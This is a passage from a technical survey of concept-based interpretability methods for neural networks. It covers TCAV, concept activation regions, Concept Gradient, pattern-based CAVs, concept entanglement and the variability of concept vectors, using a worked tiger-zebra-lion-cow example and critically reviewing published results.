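| Tiger | (1, 1) | yes | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | yes | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lion | (1, −1) | no | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

Each animal scores highest for its own class, so the linear output layer classifies all four correctly. But no line separates the striped animals from the plain ones, because the midpoint between the tiger and the zebra is the same as the midpoint between the lion and the cow, (0, 0). A linear function that is positive for both striped animals must be positive at (0, 0), and one that is negative for both plain animals must be negative there. The best line gets three of the four animals right.

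Some methods compute the concept vector by subtracting the mean of the negative examples from the mean of the positive ones. Both means are (0, 0), so the difference is zero and gives no direction. Logistic regression also gives zero weights. With real pictures, the groups would not balance exactly, so either method would return a short vector that depends on the sample. TCAV then scales the vector to length 1, which hides how short it was.

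The tiger score has the gradient (1, 1) and the zebra score has the gradient (−1, −1), so a step in any direction changes the two scores by opposite amounts. TCAV therefore can't show that stripes favour both animals, whichever concept vector is used.

The stripes case shows that a classifier can separate a concept's examples badly even when the network has sufficiently learned the concept. *FastCAV* (2025), a paper on a faster way to compute concept vectors, repeats a common inference from the original TCAV work that bad separation means the network has not sufficiently learned the concept.

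### How common the problem is likely to be

The argument shows that a network can classify perfectly without separating stripes, but not how often this happens. The example only works because the four class centres lie in one plane. With a third unit, they would normally not lie in one plane, and by Cover's theorem a flat boundary could then separate them under any grouping. ResNet-50 has 1,000 categories and 2,048 channels in its last block, so a hyperplane can almost certainly separate the centres of the categories a concept covers from the other centres, whichever categories those are. It may still misclassify pictures that lie far from the centre of their category.

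Fewer concepts are linearly separable in narrower layers. For ten class centres in five dimensions, Cover's formula gives 764 separable groupings out of 1,024, so about a quarter of all possible concepts would not be separable.

Some kinds of training may also favour separable concepts. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) derives conditions under which a model trained to predict the next word makes its underlying concepts linearly separable. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that vision models need linear representations to handle new combinations of concepts. That argument does not apply to a classifier that only has to name the same four animals. Still, *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) reports that earlier probing studies largely confirmed linear separability in many modern models, so the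 stripes arrangement may be uncommon for the concepts people usually test.

### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar require only concept smoothness, so the tiger and the zebra can lie in separate parts of one region. To apply this requirement, they need a way to measure closeness and a way to draw the region's boundary.

A kernel $\kappa(a, a')$ measures closeness with a number that grows as two points approach each other. With $n$ positive examples $a_j^+$ and $n$ negative examples $a_j^-$, the concept density at a point $a$ is

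$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \kappa(a, a_j^+) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \kappa(a, a_j^-)$$

The density has the same sign as the examples, positive or negative, that are more concentrated around the point. A density near zero can mean that the two balance or that the point is far from all examples.

Take the kernel $\exp(-\lVert a - a' \rVert^2)$ and compute the density at the tiger's position, (1, 1). The squared distance is 0 to the tiger itself, 8 to the zebra, and 4 to both the lion and the cow, so

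$$\rho(1,1) = \frac{1 + e^{-8}}{2} - \frac{e^{-4} + e^{-4}}{2} \approx 0.500 - 0.018 \approx 0.48$$

The density is also 0.48 at the zebra and −0.48 at the lion and the cow. It is positive throughout the top right and bottom left quarters of the plane, negative in the other two, and zero on the axes. The sign of the density therefore sorts all four animals correctly.

One could define the region as all points with positive density, but then testing a new picture means comparing it with every example. To avoid this, Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier, which assigns a point to the region if

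$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lambda_j^+ \, \kappa(a, a_j^+) - \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lambda_j^- \, \kappa(a, a_j^-) + \beta > 0$$

Fitting chooses the nonnegative weights $\lambda$ and the constant $\beta$. Many weights are usually zero, so those examples don't affect the classifier's output. For the four animals, all the weights are equal and $\beta$ is zero, which gives the same two quarters as the density.

With $R_C$ as the concept activation region (CAR) for concept $C$, the counterpart of the TCAV score is

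$$\mathrm{TCAR}_{C,k} = \frac{\lvert \{x \in X_k : h(x) \in R_C\} \rvert}{\lvert X_k \rvert}$$

This is the share of pictures in class $k$ whose activations fall inside the region. For "striped", it is 1 for tigers and zebras and 0 for lions and cows.

TCAV measures the share of pictures whose class score would rise with a little more of the concept, while TCAR measures the share that seem to show the concept. The TCAR formula doesn't include the part of the network that makes the prediction, so if a network recognises fire engines by their shape but its activations still record their colour, the TCAR score for "red" will be close to 1.

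Crabbé and van der Schaar also prove that their explanations stay the same under any invertible transformation of the latent space that preserves distances, such as a rotation. The proof requires a radial kernel, one that depends only on the distance between two points. With such a kernel, both the density and the optimisation that finds $\lambda$ and $\beta$ depend on the activations only through the distances between them. For instance, rotating the four animals by 45 degrees leaves the density at the tiger at 0.48.

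This requirement is sensible, but a linear support vector machine also meets it, because its maximum-margin hyperplane rotates with the points. Both methods can still be affected by a change of scale. Doubling one unit's activations and halving the next layer's weights on them leaves the network's predictions unchanged but changes the distances between points.

### Tests on digits, heartbeats, birds and tumours

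Crabbé and van der Schaar compared regions with vectors on three kinds of data. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and abnormal heartbeats, and an Inception V3 network to identify 200 bird species. The concepts were four features of digits (such as loops), four types of abnormal heartbeat, and 112 attributes of birds (such as wing colour). For each concept and layer, they fitted a linear classifier and a Gaussian-kernel classifier to 200 positive and 200 negative examples, and tested both on held-out data.

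The curved boundaries were more accurate than the linear ones, especially in the last layers. The paper's explanation is that linear separation gets harder as layers become narrower. This is plausible for the digits, where the last hidden layer had only five units for ten classes. On the birds, the curved classifier reached 93% in Inception V3's last hidden layer. In the same test on a ResNet-50, it reached 89% and the linear one 87%, so the curved boundary helped little there.

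They then used human annotations to find the share of examples in each class that show each concept, and measured how well both scores correlated with that share.

| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV linked American crows to yellow wings and missed the curve in the digit 2. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the bird photographs, the correlation for TCAR fell only to 0.82, so its region classifiers did not depend much on the backgrounds.

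But the comparison favours TCAR, because TCAR estimates the same share that it is compared with. Any accurate concept detector would do well, even one that had nothing to do with the network. TCAV estimates a concept's influence on the prediction, which may be small even if every member of a class shows the concept. The heartbeat comparison has a further problem, because the network chose between only two classes. If only a linear step and the conversion to probabilities follow the layer, the TCAV score can again only be 0 or 1, so it can't match a share such as 10%. The crow's yellow wings are still a bad sign for TCAV, but the table doesn't show that TCAR better identifies what a network relies on.

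The paper's medical case used records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer. A network learned to predict whether a patient would die of the disease. Its inputs included two Gleason scores, which describe how abnormal the tumour tissue looks, but not the grade from 1 to 5 that doctors derive from them. Crabbé and van der Schaar treated each grade as a concept. The concept classifiers were 90% to 100% accurate on new patients, and patients with higher grades had higher predicted mortality. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network rediscovered the grading system.

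The classifiers in this case had a linear kernel, so flat boundaries were enough and the case doesn't support curved regions. The claim of rediscovery is also stronger than the evidence. The grade is a simple function of the two Gleason scores. For instance, a sum of 6 or less means grade 1, and a sum of 8 means grade 4. A classifier might therefore recover the grades from a layer that merely passes the scores on. Fitting the same classifiers to an untrained copy of the network would test this.

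### A derivative without a straight line

TCAR drops the derivative that connects a concept to a prediction, but *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) keeps it without assuming that the concept is linear.

Their method uses a second model, $q$, which computes the degree of the concept from the activations and may be non-linear. They make it by copying the original network and training the copy on the concept labels. At first only the last layer may change, and then one earlier layer after another, until accuracy on held-out data stops improving. The concept gradient at $a$ is

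$$\mathrm{CG}(a) = \frac{\nabla q(a) \cdot \nabla g_k(a)}{\lVert \nabla q(a) \rVert^2}$$

where $g_k$ gives the score of class $k$. The formula comes from the chain rule. There are many ways to change the activations so that $q$ rises by a small amount $\delta$, and the shortest is the step $\delta \, \nabla q / \lVert \nabla q \rVert^2$. This step changes the class score by approximately $\delta$ times the concept gradient.

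The function $q(a) = a_1 a_2$ can represent stripes, since it is 1 for the striped animals and −1 for the others. Its gradient is $(a_2, a_1)$, which is (1, 1) at the tiger and (−1, −1) at the zebra. The concept gradient is $2/2 = 1$ for the tiger score at the tiger, 1 for the zebra score at the zebra, and −1 for the lion score at the lion. Stripes therefore count in favour of both striped animals, which no single vector could show.

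If $q$ is linear, the concept gradient has the same sign as TCAV's sensitivity and differs only in scale. Where $q$ is nearly flat, the formula divides by a number close to zero. At (0.1, 0.1), for example, the concept gradient for the tiger score is 10 only because $q$ barely changes there.

Bai and colleagues first tested the method on a network with two inputs. The concepts were $c_0 = \sin(0.5388\,x_0)$ and $c_1 = \sin(0.9198\,x_1)$, and the network learned to output $0.3633\,c_0 + 0.2271\,c_1$, so the two coefficients are the true derivatives of the output with respect to the concepts. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for the concept gradient and between 0.035 and 0.066 for concept vectors in three layers.

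A hyperplane can separate each of the two sine concepts, although the paper presents them as a simple case in which linear separability fails. The inputs only ran from −1.65 to 1.65, and both sines rise steadily over that range, so a threshold on either concept is equivalent to a threshold on one input. The concepts do lack an exact linear encoding, and the result shows that a straight line estimates the size of an effect badly when the concept is curved, even if it can sort the examples.

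The second test used the 112 bird attributes, which the method ranked by importance for each picture. The score was the share of the bird's actual attributes that ranked in the top 30. A random ranking would score about 27%.

| Network | TCAV | Concept gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 73.5% | 98.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 61.5% | 97.8% |
| VGG16 | 72.2% | 97.6% |

The gains are 25 to 36 percentage points, although the paper's introduction reports a 6% improvement in the best result. As in the comparison of TCAR and TCAV, the test counts all of a bird's attributes as important to the network.

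The single-concept formula ignores correlations between attributes. A joint version accounts for them by considering all 112 attributes together and estimating the effect of changing one while the rest stay fixed. It scored 31.5%, barely better than random ranking. Bai and colleagues take this as a reason to treat concepts separately, since those results agree better with the labels. The low score could also mean that the network relies on only some of the attributes that birds of a species share, or that the joint calculation is unstable with so many related concepts.

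### When the classifier learns the concept itself

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed that a powerful probe can learn labels that the network doesn't represent. Methods that use curved regions or concept gradients are more prone to this problem than methods that use vectors. In Concept Gradient, several layers of the concept model may train on the concept labels, so the model could learn to detect stripes from the original network's activations even if that network never learned to distinguish them. Bai and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. If a layer holds redundant information, the original network and the concept model may rely on different parts of it, and then their gradients won't align.

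For regions, the problem is clearest when a concept covers whole classes, as in the stripes example and the test on digits. A network that classifies well puts each class in its own cluster, and a sufficiently flexible boundary can enclose any selection of clusters, "tiger or cow" as well as "striped". The smoothness assumption then holds for every such concept, including meaningless ones, so finding such a boundary shows only that the network can tell its classes apart.

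Linear classifiers have this weakness too. In the four-animal layer, a horizontal line separates tigers and cows from zebras and lions, so the meaningless concept gets a perfect concept vector while stripes get none. Crabbé and van der Schaar checked significance with a permutation test, but shuffling individual labels removes the concept and also mixes the labels within each cluster, so the test can't expose this weakness. A better control would assign whole classes to the positive or negative side at random and compare the accuracy for these invented concepts with the accuracy for the real one.

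A curved classifier can learn the wrong concept from badly chosen examples as easily as a linear one can. In a small test on film reviews, the classifier for "positive adjective" was 87% accurate on new sentences. The examples of the concept were sentences with positive adjectives, but the counterexamples came from a collection of poems, so the classifier may have learned to recognise poetry instead.

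Two studies from 2026 compared linear probes with probes that are small neural networks. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) looked for colours and spatial relations, such as one object being left of another, in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the last layer, the neural network scored barely higher than the linear probe on the paper's measure of how much a probe extracts, with 0.319 against 0.292 for colour and 0.086 against 0.066 for spatial relations.

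In the early layers, the probe found much more spatial information, up to 0.214. But the same probe reached 0.218 when given only a list of the words in the text, so most of the apparent gain could come from the probe's own computation rather than CLIP's. A linear probe on the word list scored even higher, at 0.359, so a more flexible probe doesn't always perform better.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested probes for 17 concepts in passages of text, using three language models. Each probe's score was the probability that it ranked a passage with the concept above one without it. A concept counted as non-linear if a two-layer probe scored at least 0.03 higher than a linear one. Six concepts met this condition in each of two models, and five did in the third.

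The list is inconsistent, though, because it includes "legal formality" and "negation density", and the same paper reports that the two-layer probe did worse than the linear one on both. The four likelier cases are frustration, the sentiment of film reviews, toxicity and deference. Both probes were close to guessing on causation, contrast and hedging. A curved boundary probably doesn't explain the linear probe's failure on these three, since the two-layer probe couldn't find one either.

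### Reading and changing a region

Unlike a concept vector, a region has no list of weights to compare with others or add to an activation vector. The user can check whether a picture falls inside it, but the only description of its boundary is a sum over hundreds of examples. Lee and colleagues consider this loss of interpretability a drawback of non-linear methods. The loss matters because, as Marconato and colleagues put it, a representation is interpretable only if its recipient can understand it.

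Crabbé and van der Schaar can still do some of what a concept vector allows. They can compare two concepts by how much their regions overlap, and they can apply ordinary heat-map methods to the concept density to see which pixels make a picture count as "striped". On handwritten digits, the maps for "loop" and "curvature" had a correlation of 0.71, which makes sense because loops are curved. Some of the maps for birds' breasts highlighted pixels outside the breast.

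They also propose a local concept vector, the gradient of the density, $\nabla \rho(a)$, whose direction can vary with position. At (0.5, 0.5), between the origin and the tiger, it is about (0.37, 0.37), and multiplying it by the gradient of the tiger score gives a sensitivity of 0.74. The zebra score has the same sensitivity at (−0.5, −0.5). The density peaks near each animal and falls off on every side. A tiger picture at (1.5, 1.5) is further from the plain animals and gets a higher tiger score, yet the local vector there points back towards the cluster, so the sensitivity is −0.60. Counting signs as TCAV does would suggest that stripes lower the tiger score for this picture.

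Invertible networks offer another way to change a non-linear concept. *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (2020) trains a separate network, without changing the original, to map activations into a space where different coordinates represent different concepts. Because the mapping works in both directions, a user can change one concept and convert the result back into activations.

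In the stripes example, the translation could be $(a_1, a_2) \mapsto (a_1, \, a_1 a_2)$, which is invertible as long as $a_1$ isn't zero. The second coordinate is then 1 for striped animals and −1 for plain ones. Changing it to −1 and translating back moves the tiger from (1, 1) to the lion's position, (1, −1), and the zebra from (−1, −1) to the cow's, (−1, 1). The same edit in the new space therefore moves the tiger down and the zebra up in the original one.

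A layer also discards some information about the picture, and *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) uses invertible networks to recover this information and translate it into concepts too. The drawback of these readable coordinates is that the translation is itself a trained neural network, which could equally well have given "tiger or cow" its own coordinate.

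## Why the classifier's weight vector can miss the concept's direction

TCAV and related methods train a classifier to detect a concept, then treat its weight vector as the direction in which the activations would move if a picture showed more of that concept. The weight vector can differ from that direction, even when a hyperplane separates the examples perfectly.

### Detecting a concept and adding it

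In the earlier example with brightness, the concept's direction was (1, 0), but the boundary's weight vector was (1, −1). Unit 2 doesn't respond to the concept, but it gets a large weight because it measures brightness. At brightness $s$, a picture has the activations $(1+s, s)$ with the concept and $(s, s)$ without it. Unit 1 can therefore have the same activation for a dark picture with the concept and a bright one without it. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 cancels the brightness, leaving 1 with the concept and 0 without it. The rug channel in the cat example had a negative weight for the same reason.

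Real activations also contain noise. Suppose brightness has variance $\tau^2$ and each unit has its own noise with variance $\sigma^2$, all normally distributed. The best linear separator then points along

$$w \propto \Bigl(1,\; -\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\Bigr)$$

If brightness varies as much as the noise, the weight vector is (1, −0.5), about 27 degrees from the concept's direction. If brightness has nine times the variance of the noise, the vector is (1, −0.9), 42 degrees off. More examples don't help, because the formula already assumes unlimited data. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) prove in *Navigating Neural Space* that the weight vectors of support vector machines and logistic regression tilt in this way whenever the unrelated signal is neither parallel nor perpendicular to the concept.

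Subtracting the mean of the negative examples from the mean of the positive ones gives (1, 0), the right direction, because brightness averages out. But (1, 0) is a worse detector than (1, −1), because raising the brightness by 1 raises the score of (1, 0) as much as adding the concept does, and doesn't change the score of (1, −1).

Suppose the positive examples are also one unit brighter on average, perhaps because more of them were taken outdoors. The difference of means becomes (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1), which is about 27 degrees from the concept's direction. The separator still tends to (1, −1) if brightness varies much more than the noise. So the difference of means misses the concept's direction when an unrelated signal has a different average in the two groups, while the separator misses it when that signal varies within them.

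### The usual estimators

In the table, example $j$ has activation vector $a_j$ and label $t_j$, which is 1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the mean activation vectors of the positive and negative examples, respectively.

| Estimator | Concept vector |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine | the $w$ that minimises $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \max\bigl(0,\, 1 - t_j(w \cdot a_j + b)\bigr) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ |
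| Logistic regression | the $w$ that minimises $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \log\bigl(1 + e^{-t_j(w \cdot a_j + b)}\bigr)$, often with the same penalty |
| Ridge regression | the $w$ that minimises $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (t_j - w \cdot a_j - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ |
| Difference of means | $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ |
| Pattern-based CAV | the $h$ that minimises $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \lVert a_j - t_j h - m \rVert^2$, where $m$ is a constant vector |

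According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, the original TCAV code uses a support vector machine by default, and the official code also offers logistic regression.

Pahde and colleagues proposed the pattern-based CAV, using an idea from brain imaging research. The first three estimators in the table predict the label from the activations. The pattern-based CAV predicts the activations from the label, one unit at a time, so a unit that doesn't change with the label gets a weight of zero however useful it is for cancelling something else. The solution is

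$$h = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}$$

With yes-or-no labels, this formula gives exactly the same direction as the difference of means. It also works for concepts that come in degrees, such as the area of a cell nucleus. Graziani and colleagues fit their regression concept vectors to predict the measurement from the activations, so these vectors can miss the concept's direction in the same way as a classifier's weight vector.

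Some of the other estimators are also more similar than they look. FastCAV subtracts the mean of all the examples from the mean of the positive ones. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the resulting vector differs from the difference of means only in length. FastCAV is reported to be 46 times faster on average than fitting a classifier.

They also show that ridge regression approaches the difference of means when the penalty is strong and the groups are equally large. In the brightness example, the penalty $\lambda$ adds to the noise variance. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\tau^2 = 9$, a penalty of 90 changes the vector from (1, −0.9) to (1, −0.09), which is only 5 degrees from the concept's direction. Users who tune the penalty for accuracy therefore also change the vector's direction, usually without checking it.

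Logistic regression without a penalty can also miss the concept's direction when units are on different scales. Suppose the concept moves the activations by (1, 1) and the fitted weights also point along (1, 1). If unit 1's values are then multiplied by ten, the concept moves the activations by (10, 1). A tenth of the old weight on unit 1 now gives the same predictions, so the weights become (0.1, 1), which is 79 degrees from the concept's direction. The difference of means becomes (10, 1), which still matches the concept's direction. Rescaling all units to a common range before fitting reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues report that users often skip this step.

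### Tests on concepts with a known direction

Checking a vector against the true direction requires pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept. Pahde and colleagues made such pairs from three datasets. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one of five age groups. They also generated artificial birds in ten classes. Each class had one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and the other parts were random.

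For each pair, the true direction is the difference between the two activation vectors. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the pattern-based CAV had a higher average cosine similarity with these differences than the vector from a support vector machine. The support vector machine was better at separating the examples, though. Rescaling the units brought the classifiers' vectors closer to the true direction, but the pattern-based CAV was still closer.

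They then computed TCAV scores for the birds. Since only one part identified each class, a network that classified the birds well had to use that part, and the score should have been far from the neutral 0.5. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern-based CAV gave scores at the maximum distance from 0.5, but the classifiers' vectors did not. For ResNet-18, all the vectors did. This distance ignores the sign, so a vector that made every class-defining part seem to count against its class would also have scored perfectly. However, for the pattern-based CAV, maps of the sensitivity at each position showed a positive effect on the correct parts.

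The most practical test was to make networks stop relying on the timestamps and the brightness. Pahde and colleagues trained each network further with an added penalty, the square of the sensitivity $\nabla g_k(a) \cdot v$ for the unwanted concept's vector $v$. If $v$ points the wrong way, the penalty suppresses the wrong thing. They measured accuracy on unaltered pictures and on pictures that all contained the timestamp or the extra brightness. The results for VGG16 were:

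| Vector | X-rays, unaltered | X-rays, altered | Skin, unaltered | Skin, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78% | 50% | 82% | 28% |
| Logistic regression | 72% | 63% | 82% | 37% |
| Ridge regression | 71% | 61% | 82% | 31% |
| Support vector machine | 69% | 70% | 81% | 36% |
| Pattern-based CAV | 78% | 75% | 80% | 69% |

The difference on the skin pictures is large, but the other networks gave more mixed results. On ResNet-18, logistic regression did better than the pattern-based CAV on the altered X-rays (74% against 67%). The pattern-based CAV did better on the altered skin pictures (73% against 60%), but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 84% to 76%. When the unwanted concept was a real one, the plasters visible in some skin photographs, all the vectors gave similar accuracy.

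The birds are also a favourable case for the difference of means, because their other parts were random and averaged out. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifiers when the goal is only to detect a concept.

### Concepts that occur together

Ordinary photographs with a concept usually also differ, on average, in other properties from those without it. Suppose half the people in a dataset are men, and 30% of the men and none of the women have beards. Suppose also that a beard moves the activations by (1, 0) and being male moves them by (0, 1).

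All the people with beards are men, compared with 41% of the people without beards. The difference of means for "beard" is therefore about (1, 0.59). For "male", it is (0.3, 1), because 30% of the men and none of the women have beards. The true directions are at right angles, but these two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.73. Each vector responds to both concepts. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls this entanglement and offers visualisations that help users find such associations in a dataset and a model.

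A classifier can do better than the difference of means here, because the men without beards are counterexamples. But if the activations are noisy, it will still give "male" some weight, since knowing that someone is a woman rules out a beard. Measurements on real concepts suggest that the difference of means is more entangled than the classifier's weight vector. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared the vectors for different objects in ResNet-50, using the same weights at every position, the average cosine similarity was 0.36 for the difference of means and 0.07 for classifiers.

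In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues studied entanglement in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces labelled with 40 attributes. They computed pattern-based CAVs in networks trained to recognise blond hair. The similarities between the vectors closely followed how often the attributes occurred together. One group of similar vectors represented attributes more common in men, such as moustaches and neckties, and another represented attributes more common in women, such as heavy makeup and lipstick. Vectors from different groups, such as "moustache" and "makeup", tended to point in opposite directions.

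Their remedy adjusts all the vectors together without changing the network. With the CAVs, each of length 1, as the rows of a matrix $V$, they minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAV}} + \alpha \, \lVert V V^\top - I \rVert_F^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAV}}$ is the pattern-based loss summed over the concepts. The entries of $VV^\top$ are the cosine similarities between the vectors, and $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second term adds up the squares of all the unwanted similarities. Users can also give more weight to particular pairs.

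In the beard example, the "beard" vector starts 30 degrees from its true direction and the "male" vector starts 17 degrees from its own. Turning both by the same amount until they are at right angles leaves each about 7 degrees off. Projection, a simpler method, keeps one vector fixed and removes its component from the other, so any error in the fixed vector passes to the other one. If the "male" vector is fixed, it stays 17 degrees off, and the corrected "beard" vector ends up 17 degrees off on the opposite side of its true direction.

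On both CelebA and artificial birds, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular within 300 rounds of training, and on average they detected their concepts only slightly less well. A well-chosen $\alpha$ even improved average detection, while a very large $\alpha$ made the vectors nearly useless. The effect varied by concept, with "pale skin" improving the most and "young" declining the most.

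Erogullari and colleagues then used the vectors to edit faces with an image generator. Moving along the original "necktie" vector also added moustaches and glasses, while moving along the adjusted vector mostly added a necktie. In another test, they put a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and a white box on half of the pictures with timestamps and 10% of the rest. Removing the original timestamp vector from the activations made the network only slightly less dependent on timestamps and considerably less accurate on clean pictures. When they removed the adjusted vector instead, the network did well on both measures.

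The method assumes that the true directions are perpendicular, which isn't always plausible. CelebA's attributes include "no beard" and "goatee", which exclude each other, so their directions are probably roughly opposite. The method also needs labels for every concept it separates, so it can't remove overlap with an unlabelled concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues are also sceptical of such penalties because a space with thousands of dimensions has so many nearly perpendicular directions that the penalty may hardly constrain the vectors unless one trains many of them together.

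However, a vector can detect a concept less accurately and still represent it better. In CelebA, a vector that detects beards partly through other male attributes will score well. Removing its reliance on those attributes can lower its score while bringing it closer to the beard concept.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes trained on look-alikes of each object were almost as accurate as the ordinary probes. The vectors of the two kinds of probe for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same room.

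They tried subtracting the look-alike vector $v_{\mathrm{fp}}$ from the ordinary one by projection:

$$v_{\mathrm{new}} = v - (v_{\mathrm{fp}} \cdot v)\, v_{\mathrm{fp}}$$

For "car", images generated to match the new vector contained much less road and vegetation. But the look-alikes may include vans, which also have wheels and windows, so the subtraction can also remove part of the car concept. Adding the look-alikes to the negative examples might work better.

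To replace plain accuracy, they propose three kinds of measure.

Hard accuracy is a probe's accuracy on test pictures whose backgrounds have been replaced with random pictures that don't contain the object. A probe that recognises horses by the pasture behind them should do badly on this measure.

The segmentation score measures how much of the evidence for the concept comes from the object itself. Each position $p$ contributes $\phi_p = v_p \cdot a_p + b/P$ to the probe's output, where $P$ is the number of positions. With $\phi_p^+$ as the positive contributions and $m_p$ equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the score for one picture is

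$$\frac{\sum_p m_p \, \phi_p^+}{\sum_p \phi_p^+}$$

Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe's output changes when someone alters a picture without altering the concept, for instance by flipping it, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing its background. If $\Delta_i$ is the resulting change in the activations of picture $i$, and $v$ has length 1, the robustness over $N$ pictures is

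$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\lvert v \cdot \Delta_i \rvert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}$$

The table shows results for vectors with the same weights at every position, each trained on 50 positive and 50 negative pictures. The segmentation vector is trained on masks, as in Net2Vec, and the mixed vector is the average of the classifier and segmentation vectors.

| Vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
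|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Difference of means | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.913 |
| Segmentation | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Mixed | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 | 0.968 |

The segmentation vector had the lowest ordinary accuracy but the best results on the other three measures, so choosing by ordinary accuracy would have ruled it out. None of the vectors did well on hard accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Some of the drop may come from the swapped backgrounds, since a horse pasted into a kitchen is unlike the images the network was trained on.

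The difference of means came last on all three new measures, although it won most of the comparisons by Pahde and colleagues. This is probably because certain backgrounds tend to appear with certain objects in these photographs. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, the one exception hardly changes the average, but a classifier can use it to reduce the weight on grass. Consistent with this, more training pictures improved the classifiers but not the difference of means, which was already accurate with very few and is therefore a reasonable choice when examples are scarce.

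Moving ResNet-50's activations along any of the "dog" vectors still raised the probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other categories. In several late layers, the dog breeds didn't stand out. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute this to the vectors' poor alignment with the concept, since concepts usually become easier to separate towards the output.

High robustness means little unless the vector also detects the concept. In a layer with 100,352 activations, a random vector would have an expected robustness of about 0.997, higher than any value in the table, because it is nearly perpendicular to every change.

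A vector that detects the concept and is robust to other changes can still point in the wrong direction. In the brightness example, the separator (1, −1) detects the concept and has a robustness of 1 to changes in brightness, while the concept's true direction, (1, 0), has a robustness of only 0.29. Someone who wants to move activations along the vector needs to make the comparison that Pahde and colleagues made, using pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept.

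## How the vector changes with the examples, the layer and the position in the image

Running TCAV twice on the same network, with the same striped pictures but different random negative pictures, can give scores of 0.7 and 0.5. A score of 0.7 suggests that stripes favour the category, while 0.5 suggests that they have no consistent effect. The dataset, the layer and the place where the stripes appear can also change the result, and averaging over repeated runs doesn't remove those changes.

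### Drawing new random pictures

In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau work out how fast the vector settles as the user adds random pictures. They keep the concept pictures fixed, because these are expensive to collect, and let the number $N$ of random pictures grow. The simplest case is the difference of means. The mean of the concept pictures stays constant, and the mean of $N$ independent random pictures has the covariance $\Sigma_z / N$, where $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance of their activations. The variances of all the vector's entries then add up to

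$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}$$

Ten times as many random pictures therefore cut the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third.

For logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, Wenkmann and Garreau prove the same rate under four assumptions.

1. The random activations surround the average of the concept pictures, so that some of them lie beyond it in every direction.
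2. As random pictures come to outnumber concept pictures, the classifier's constant $b$ falls at a matching rate, so that $N e^{b}$ approaches a fixed number.
3. The weight vector approaches a fixed vector.
4. Very large activations are rare. This holds for any layer whose activations have an upper limit.

The theorem relies heavily on the third assumption. It shows how fast the vector approaches its limit, but assumes that the limit exists. Adding random pictures can't correct a bias in the concept pictures.

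Wenkmann and Garreau tested the rate on ResNet-50 with 10 to 300 random pictures and fitted a curve of the form $a/N + b$ to the results. If $b$ were zero, the variance would fall by a factor of 30 over that range. These are the values of the fitted curves for one layer:

| Estimator | Fitted variance | With 10 random pictures | With 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
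| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The reported decline in variance as pictures are added is roughly $1/N$ for all the estimators. This fits the difference of means fairly well, but the support vector machine, TCAV's default, barely became more stable. Its training is random, which may explain the variance that extra pictures don't remove.

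The vector also varies with the sample of concept pictures. Schnoor and colleagues treat both the concept pictures and the random pictures as random samples. They find that the difference of means has the covariance $\Sigma^+/n + \Sigma^-/N$, where $n$ and $N$ are the numbers of concept and random pictures, and $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariances of the two groups. If both groups vary equally, going from 50 pictures of each kind to 50 concept pictures and 5,000 random ones reduces the variance by only about half. To reduce it much further, the user needs more concept pictures.

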